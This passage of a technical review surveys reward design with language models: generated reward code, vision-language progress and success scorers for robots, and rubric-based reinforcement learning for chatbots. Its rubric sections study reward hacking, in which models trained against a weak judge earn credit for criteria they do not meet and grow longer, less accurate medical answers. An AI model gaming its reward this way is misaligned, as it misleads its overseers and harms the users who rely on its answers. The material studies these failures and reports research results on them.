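| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | −25.1 to 51.9 |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this is weak evidence against revision because the test had little power. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and six stayed the same. When only four runs differ, the test can't give a p-value below 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, and the correction multiplied this by six, so the result could not have reached significance however much those four runs improved.

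Writing several rewards and keeping the best is a strong alternative. Given the original short prompt and three independent attempts, Haiku reached 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues also tried a small version of Eureka's search, in which Haiku wrote two rewards and then two revisions of the better one. The search scored higher on both tasks than revision guided by warnings, using the same number of training episodes and model calls, though again the differences could be due to chance.

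Selecting among generated rewards works well on DoorKey because success there depends heavily on the reward function. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards with five random seeds each, and estimated that differences between the rewards accounted for 96% of the variation in success. After a bad result on DoorKey, trying another reward is therefore more likely to help than repeating the training run with the same one.

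Automatic warnings can also make the reward worse. The simulator's running and hopping tasks have no success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents with the revised rewards earned an average return of 525, while agents that trained on the simulator's own reward for the same number of episodes earned 882.

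### The cost of the search

Nearly all the expense of a search comes from training a policy on every candidate reward. Querying the language model is cheap; Wang and colleagues logged 466 requests to the three models at an estimated total cost of $9.49.

| RDA search | Candidates | Steps per candidate | Total steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ManiSkill task | 5 rounds of 4 | 50 million | 1 billion | 20–40 |
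| One HumanoidBench task | 5 rounds of 8 | 10 million | 400 million | 240–360 |

The humanoid tasks use fewer steps but take more GPU time because their simulator is much slower. A physical robot taking ten actions a second would need more than three years to complete a billion steps. The system built by Creus Castanyer and colleagues avoids this kind of search by checking its reward machines before training.

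Training fewer candidates lowers the quality of the result. On the package and charger tasks, RDA's average success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round, 0.51 with two and 1 with eight. Published training curves often begin only after the search has ended, so they leave out the compute used to train the candidates.

### Reusing parts and assigning roles

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MLREF* that Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in each round and can lose parts that worked. Their system stores the parts separately, for example a term for speed and a term for balance. It estimates each part's value from the language model's judgement and from how closely the part's reward followed performance during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous collection of parts.

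Liu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks with 81 training runs per task, against 80 for Eureka, so they were looking for better rewards from about the same amount of training. Their average score was 25.2% above the best earlier method on seven tasks they class as locomotion and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. But their system did best on six of the 17 tasks, while Eureka did best on eight.

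*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trained 80 candidates per task. The language model has three roles: producing unusual rewards, cautiously repairing the best reward so far, and combining two good rewards. The search favours unusual rewards in early rounds, then shifts towards repairs and combinations. It starts from a list of the five best rewards found so far. R²E had the highest average score on all 14 tasks tested.

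Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers run Eureka. A four-legged robot trained to run forward with Eureka's reward reached a speed of 6.6 in Chang and colleagues' experiments and 12.4 in Liu and colleagues'. The two teams used different language models, and their training settings may have differed too.

Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search, which is a more useful guide to the resources needed. The table shows success rates on Pen, a task for two robot hands.

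| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 0.95 |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 and required training fewer policies. The same was true on the two other tasks tested this way. A designer with a small budget should therefore reduce candidates per round before reducing rounds. On Pen, going from 80 candidates to 120 raised the success rate by only five percentage points.

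### Asking for progress instead of a reward

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search, so the designer trains one policy instead of dozens. In a single exchange, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another that estimates overall progress. The method uses the progress estimate as a potential for reward shaping and adds a bonus for success.

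Zhang and colleagues also tried using the progress estimate directly as the reward. The agent's return kept rising while its success rate fell, because some failed runs still earned a high reward. This is unsurprising, since an agent that waits at 90% progress earns 0.9 per step if progress is the reward, whereas potential-based shaping gives it a slightly negative reward for waiting.

On two difficult robot-arm tasks, the shaped version succeeded nearly every time, while the methods they compared it with, including Text2Reward, succeeded less than 15% of the time. They did not compare it with Eureka or RDA, so we don't know how much quality a designer gives up by skipping the search. A single attempt is also risky if results depend on the particular function the model writes as strongly as they did in DoorKey.

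Shaping keeps a poor progress estimate from changing which policy is best, but "best" here means only that the policy maximises the success bonus. If the success condition for the package task is that the package lies within 10 centimetres of the target, a humanoid that throws it there accurately still earns the full bonus.

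## Scoring images and video against an instruction

Reward code needs variables such as the package's position, which a simulator supplies but a camera doesn't. A designer who has only images can show them to a pretrained model, together with the instruction, and use the model's score as the reward. RM-VLM queries such a model about one proposition at a time, and RDA uses its comments to revise reward code. The methods in this section instead use a single model's judgment of the whole task as the reward.

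### Similarity, success and preference

Early versions, from 2022 and 2023, measured similarity. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, turns an image into a vector v and a sentence into a vector w. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = v · w / (|v| |w|)

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this number reflects general meaning and isn't a calibrated measure of progress. For example, a picture of the parcel on the floor beside the desk contains everything mentioned in "the parcel is on the desk", so it may score almost as high as a picture of the parcel on the desk. Designers often have to rescale the number or apply a threshold.

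A success detector answers a yes-or-no question about whether a video shows the completed task. SuccessVQA (2023) used a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Flamingo as the detector. The resulting reward is as sparse as the delivery reward, and it also contains the detector's mistakes. To test how much these weaknesses matter, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained one vision-language model to predict success and another to predict progress, then used the predictions as rewards on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies learned almost as well from predicted progress as from the simulator's true success signal, but significantly worse from predicted success.

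Judging which of two images is closer to the goal is often easier than scoring either one. RL-VLM-F (2024) collects such preferences from a vision-language model and trains a separate network to give the preferred images higher scores. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparisons directly as rewards, giving the agent 1 if the current image is closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it is further away. This ignores the size of each change, so a robot that moved towards the desk over ten comparisons and returned to its starting point in one would still earn 9 points.

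### Estimating progress

A progress estimate is the fraction of the task completed so far. If a designer shows a model the frames in order and asks for a percentage for each, the model can just give rising numbers. Generative Value Learning (GVL; Ma et al., 2024) therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by its content.

GVL worked much better with commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understood the videos but were bad at writing down numbers. TOPReward shows the model the video up to time t, states that the robot in it completes the task, and asks whether this is true. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

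r(t) = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 2% to 60% during a run, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.5.

The usual test of a progress estimate is the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, which is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before it. On 497 successful runs, TOPReward reached 0.94 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, while GVL reached 0.32 with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different set of recordings, GVL reached 0.57 and TOPReward 0.43. Google's interface wraps every prompt in chat formatting, which may explain why GVL did better there. Adding such formatting to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompts lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.50.

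However, a score that tracked only elapsed time would also get a perfect 1 on this test. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos of successful runs with the wrong instructions, and the average final reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a fall in probability from roughly 19% to 0.6%. On a set of 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a score that combined several prompts ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time.

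### RoboReward

Designers can also train a model specifically to give rewards, but it needs examples of failure. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made failures out of these successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot.
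- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ends with the task partly done.

Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). GPT-5 mini described the videos and planned the new instructions, a small Qwen3 model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose scores didn't fit. The training data also includes recordings from RoboArena, in which people had scored real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the resulting 45,072 examples. For the benchmark, a person checked every test example, and 2,831 remained.

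The scoring rules cover only the final state, so a robot that takes the parcel to the desk through the lab still gets a 5. RoboReward can replace a success check, but it can't enforce a rule about what happens along the way.

The table shows how far seven of the 22 models tested in January 2026 were from the correct score, on average.

| Model | Error, all test data | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
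| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

General models have since caught up. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 0.63 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to very high.

GPT-5 mini may rank second partly because it helped choose the examples. The RoboArena column is more informative about real failures because people supplied those scores. Fine-tuning the 8B model reduced its error there by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 on the other recordings. A 4B model trained without the artificial failures did just as well on RoboArena (0.80) but much worse overall (1.45). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help because they cover many more robots and scenes.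 But the same process generated most of the test failures, so part of the gain may come from learning what that process produces.

#### Training a robot on the scores

The researchers then used the scores to train a physical robot arm on two tasks that were not in the training data. The arm started from a policy already trained on many demonstrations and practised each task for 6,000 steps (at least 86 attempts). The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

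| Who or what gave the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the gap between RoboReward and the person is uncertain. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robotics, is clearer.

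Some of Gemini's mistakes were obvious to a human viewer. In one run the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer did open, and its description stopped just before the grasp. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

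### When progress stops or goes backwards

Many progress models learn from labels based on time. Wu and colleagues took frames at regular intervals from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If a demonstrator spends the first half of a recording lining up the gripper, the model learns that an untouched object means the task is half done. *Event2Reward* (October 2026) adds comparisons between moments in the same run, using failed runs as well as successful ones.

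*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The tests included cases where the usual signs of progress are misleading, such as a robot that moves without any effect, or one that achieves a goal and then undoes it. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select or filter them, but scores for individual moments tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. No evaluator signalled that the camera had missed the decisive view. RoboReward was good at filtering finished runs but the worst at detecting lost progress. Its clipped training videos are successful runs cut short, so they rarely show a robot undoing its own work.

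#### A benchmark with errors and recovery

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot runs released in October. People marked the stages of each task and every frame that belongs to an error, such as a dropped object. The robot either turned parcels over to expose their labels or scanned medicine bottles and put them away.

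They also explain why the usual correlation with frame order is a bad test for such runs. If a robot drops a bottle and the model correctly lowers its estimate, the correlation falls. ReSTEP instead compares the estimate with a target that goes down during errors. If progress is v at the start of an error that lasts L frames, and it was rising by α per frame before that, the target falls in each frame by

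β = min(α, v/L)

Suppose progress is 0.4 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame. A 50-frame error lowers the target to 0.3, and the target then climbs again to reach the end of the stage on time. The size of the drop is a convention, since it depends on how long the error lasted rather than how much work it undid.

The progress estimator REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. It then picks the peak nearest to its previous estimate. If an image fits both 20% and 80% progress, averaging the two would give 50%, which is wrong in either case. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when it used the median of the distribution. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same labels, had a similar error of 3.5 points, and SARM's estimates followed the order of the targets slightly better than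 REMORA's.

These results are weak evidence about general-purpose judges, because both methods were trained and tested on the same two tasks. Every run also ends in success, and only 26 of the 316 test runs contain errors, so a model could do well on ReSTEP without being able to recognise a run that never recovers.

### Describing first and grading second

Judges often score failures as successes because the instruction leads them to expect success. Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress in unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed from frame to frame, so it rewarded any movement.

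Their method, Describe and Assess, keeps the instruction away from the model while it describes the scene:

1. A model reads the instruction, looks at the video and lists the objects involved, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate query, a model receives the video and this list but not the instruction, and describes what happens in each frame.
3. In a third query, a model receives the instruction and the description. It writes down what the finished task would look like, then scores each frame against that.

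Without the list in step 1, the description might leave out an object that matters, but the list shouldn't reveal what the robot is supposed to do with the objects.

Memmel and colleagues tested Describe and Assess on 54 recordings of 14 tasks, half of them failed attempts. They measured how well the final scores matched the correct ranking of the runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. With Gemini 3 Flash, Describe and Assess reached 0.67. Asking the same model directly gave about 0.44, RoboReward 0.43, GVL 0.27 and TOPReward 0.24.

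The method helps less with stronger models. On RoboReward's benchmark, it reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.70 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-6 Astra, the error was 0.63, the same as GPT-5.5's without the method.

A physical robot told to put the fruit in the bowl kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of practice with rewards from Describe and Assess, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which gave high scores to successes and failures alike, it succeeded 5% of the time. TOPReward ran on a smaller model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

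The written descriptions let a person see where a score came from. When a robot had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8, the method gave it 92% and noted the shortfall. A user who meant "exactly" can see that this score is too generous. But the assessor can only use what is in the description, and precise positions and distances are hard to put into words. The method also typically samples only eight frames. In a run of 200 steps, those frames are about 28 steps apart, so the method could miss the parcel robot cutting through the lab.

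### Costs compared with reward code

Image-based rewards need only a camera, but every score requires a query to a large model, whereas reward code takes almost no compute to run. The progress model of Wu and colleagues takes about 0.36 seconds per query, and their pairwise comparisons take 7 seconds because the model writes out its reasoning first. Describe and Assess takes about 24 seconds and 3.5 cents per video with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

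These costs are small for a physical robot but can be prohibitive in simulation. Scoring the 86 attempts in a RoboReward training run at 3.5 cents each would cost about $3. In simulation, RDA trains with each candidate reward for a tabletop task for 50 million steps, which is half a million videos if an attempt lasts 100 steps. Scoring them all would cost about $17,500 and take 137 days if the queries ran one after another.

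A person can read reward code and find the line that causes a problem. A fine-tuned model that gives a video a score, such as 4 out of 5, has no such line, so a designer has to look for errors by testing the model on many videos.

Training on these scores doesn't always improve a policy. Wu and colleagues started from a policy that succeeded on 55.6% of simulated tasks and trained it for about 768,000 steps with different rewards. Their progress model raised the success rate to 58.9%, while RoboReward lowered it to 53.4% and TOPReward to 51.1%. They trained only one policy per reward, and even the policy trained on the simulator's own reward reached just 60.7%, so the test can't separate the methods well. They also queried RoboReward every ten steps, although it was trained to grade whole attempts.

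### Robot data and new experience

The table compares the robot data used to build each reward model with the new experience that a physical robot needed for each task.

| Reward model | Robot data used to build it | New experience per task | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored examples | 6,000 steps of practice | 5% to 50%; 10% to 80% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | Samples from 24 video collections, some of people or simulations | 60 recorded attempts | Gains of 12 to 80 points on four tasks |
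| TOPReward | None | 50 demonstrations | 48% to 68% of subtasks, averaged over six tasks |
| Describe and Assess | None | About 90 minutes of practice | 10% to 100% |

In the second and third rows, the robot trains by copying recorded behaviour, without trial and error, and the scores determine which parts it copies most. TOPReward is compared with copying everything equally. Bad scores can lower performance here too. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning to choose which attempts to copy, success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, while their fine-tuned model raised it to 62%.

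The amounts of new experience are small because every robot started with a policy already trained on a lot of robot data. The policy in the TOPReward experiment, for instance, had trained on 200 hours of recordings. The robot in the fruit task could already grasp and move objects, so it mainly had to learn which one to pick up.

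## Training language models on written rubrics

A language model's behaviour is text, so a second model can judge it against a written specification without interpreting video, which a model judging a robot must do. The prompt is the starting state, each word the language model writes is an action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a judge model gives each one a reward R. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

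advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Only differences within a group matter. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### From a constitution to a rubric for each prompt

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless with about ten written principles and no human labels for harm:

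1. The chatbot answered harmful requests, criticised its answers in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that fitted a principle better.
3. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model, which gives any answer a score. Reinforcement learning used that score as the reward.

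Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels for harm. Ten principles are also much easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of labels. But the preference model outputs a single number, so a designer can't see which principle an answer satisfied. General principles also don't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question must contain.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually guided by a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well because it did not cover what each prompt required.

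They compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote:

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

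Generated rubrics can thus replace human ones if the model writing them has a good answer to work from. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it can't show whether rubric training harms qualities that rubrics tend to miss.

### The reward formula

Suppose a user writes that her father has sudden chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 5 |
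| Tells her not to let him drive | 2 |
| Lists possible causes | 2 |
| Recommends a check-up afterwards | 2 |

The judge gives each criterion i a verdict gᵢ, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An answer that mentions only the ambulance and not driving earns 7/11, or 0.64. A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns the weight of each fault it avoids. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This did slightly better than the weighted sum, but a designer can no longer trace the reward to individual criteria.

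### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model can exploit its judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The medical run used about a million answers (16 per prompt over five passes through the data) and took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

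In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the verdicts but did not influence training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly earned credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

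| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% is a share of new credits, not of the whole reward. Even so, by the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new behavior the medical model was learning earned credit only because the judge was wrong. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Exploitation of the weak judge also rose in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't avoid the problem.

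The strong judge's 15–21% is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using a score that gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and the panel members 79.7 to 80.9, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore reflect disagreement between similarly good judges. The researchers also trained only once per setting.

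#### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. The examples here use the chest-pain question.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice to call an ambulance and to unlock the front door. The answer mentions only the ambulance. |
| The judge reads in something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for not waiting. The answer says "call now" without a reason. |
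| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires the warning signs of a heart attack. The answer discusses heart health in general. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduces the number of errors without removing any one type. Clearer criteria should also help, for instance by putting the ambulance and the door in separate items. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) identifies ambiguity and underspecification as the main reasons models can satisfy a rubric's wording but not its meaning. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing such defects before training.

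### What the rubric leaves out

Accurate judging doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

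The rubrics rewarded this because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer about chest pain should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might contain. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

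Even in the comparison without a rubric, the prompt told the panel to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. But the drop in factual correctness matters under almost any interpretation of what patients want, and the training reward barely reflected it.

### How the points add up

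Adding up the verdicts can also rank answers wrongly. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer that meets everything except the ambulance criterion scores 6/11. An answer that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 5/11, although only this answer could save the father's life.

In this case, raising the ambulance weight to 7 would reverse the order. But an answer would still earn points for meeting the minor criteria whether or not it mentions an ambulance, so a model that often misses the critical decision can keep raising its reward by adding easy material.

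*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents ProRubric, a method that puts criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the ambulance and driving criteria form one group, and causes and check-up the other:

| What the answer contains | Weighted sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the ambulance | 0.55 | 0.36 |
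| Only the ambulance | 0.45 | 0 |
| The ambulance and not driving | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With grouping, an answer that mentions only the ambulance now gets no reward. The reward gap between an answer that handles the emergency fully and one that misses it widens from 0.09 to 0.27. Grouping also reduces the gain from adding isolated extras. If the model mentions the ambulance in 10% of its answers, learning to always add "don't let him drive" raises the average reward by 0.18 under the weighted sum but by only 0.06 with groups.

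ProRubric also adds a one-sentence failure clause to each group. The clause describes something that voids the group regardless of what else the answer contains, such as advice that delays urgent care.

#### What changed in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria set by physician consensus, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both.

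| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

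Training on the weighted sum halved appropriateness while raising coverage, which is the figure researchers usually publish. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, or about 25,600 answers.

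Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Every change that stopped the judge from scoring criteria one by one helped, and partial credit and a single overall rating worked as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule. For medical prompts, the overall rating is the easiest fix because it doesn't require rewriting the rubric. In science, ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

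Putting everything into a single group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage (33.5). The sparse-reward problem recurred. In about two thirds of the GRPO groups, every response received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria. The results are consistent with both explanations. Changing only how verdicts are combined recovered up to 38% of the lost appropriateness, but every model trained on a rubric reward remained well below the untrained one. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material could earn credit in other groups.

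A model trained to imitate example answers from the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score. It did worse outside medicine, losing about 5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Where good example answers exist, a designer should try training a model to imitate them before training on a rubric.

#### Checking the incentive before training

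The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9. With ProRubric, the first edit added 2.2 points and the second subtracted 2.2, so a model could still replace the key advice with a name and keep roughly the same reward. A designer can run this check with a few hundred judgments.

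### Leaving out criteria at random

A model can also exploit a rubric because the same criteria apply at every training step. If a bulleted summary always earns credit for "well organised", the model learns to begin every answer with one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers' scores with each other.

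GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

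Randomly omitting criteria hardly changed the best score but reduced the later decline. The science models still lost 16 to 18 points between their peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without omission. In medicine, omitting 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than omitting none. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, also did worse (27.0 in medicine).

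Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random omission. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of omission, both are omitted only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group similar criteria and omit them together, which improved the scores further in both fields.

### Knowing when to stop

The best scores were so similar that a designer who stopped the ordinary medical run at its peak, around step 240, would gain little from random omission. But the training judge's score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show when to stop, and regular checks by stronger judges are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap.

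They show the model both the prompt and the rubric and let it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each answer with and without the rubric in view:

gap = log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)

This is an average per token (a word or part of one) over all the answers to 300 prompts. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

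In all four training runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). It peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of training. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its best. Stopping at the weak judge's peak left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, so using the gap helped, but only slightly by this measure.

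The signal can't show what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model with answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

In the same experiment, before any training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts if it was shown the rubric. Rubric training never brought it near that score when it answered without the rubric. The model still has to learn to answer without one, because users' new questions don't come with a rubric.

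### Adding code checks and an overall score

Some requirements don't need a judge's opinion. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, prepare a rubric and short checking programs for each prompt before training starts. The programs test explicit limits such as "at most 200 words" or "don't use the word 'very'". A judge also rates each answer as a whole without seeing the rubric. When a prompt has such limits, the reward is

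R = (rubric score + share of code checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α shrinks during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of this reward and averaged its scores on two tests of instruction-following and one of writing:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.3 |
| Rubric | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 47.8 |
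| Rubric, overall score and code checks | 49.9 |

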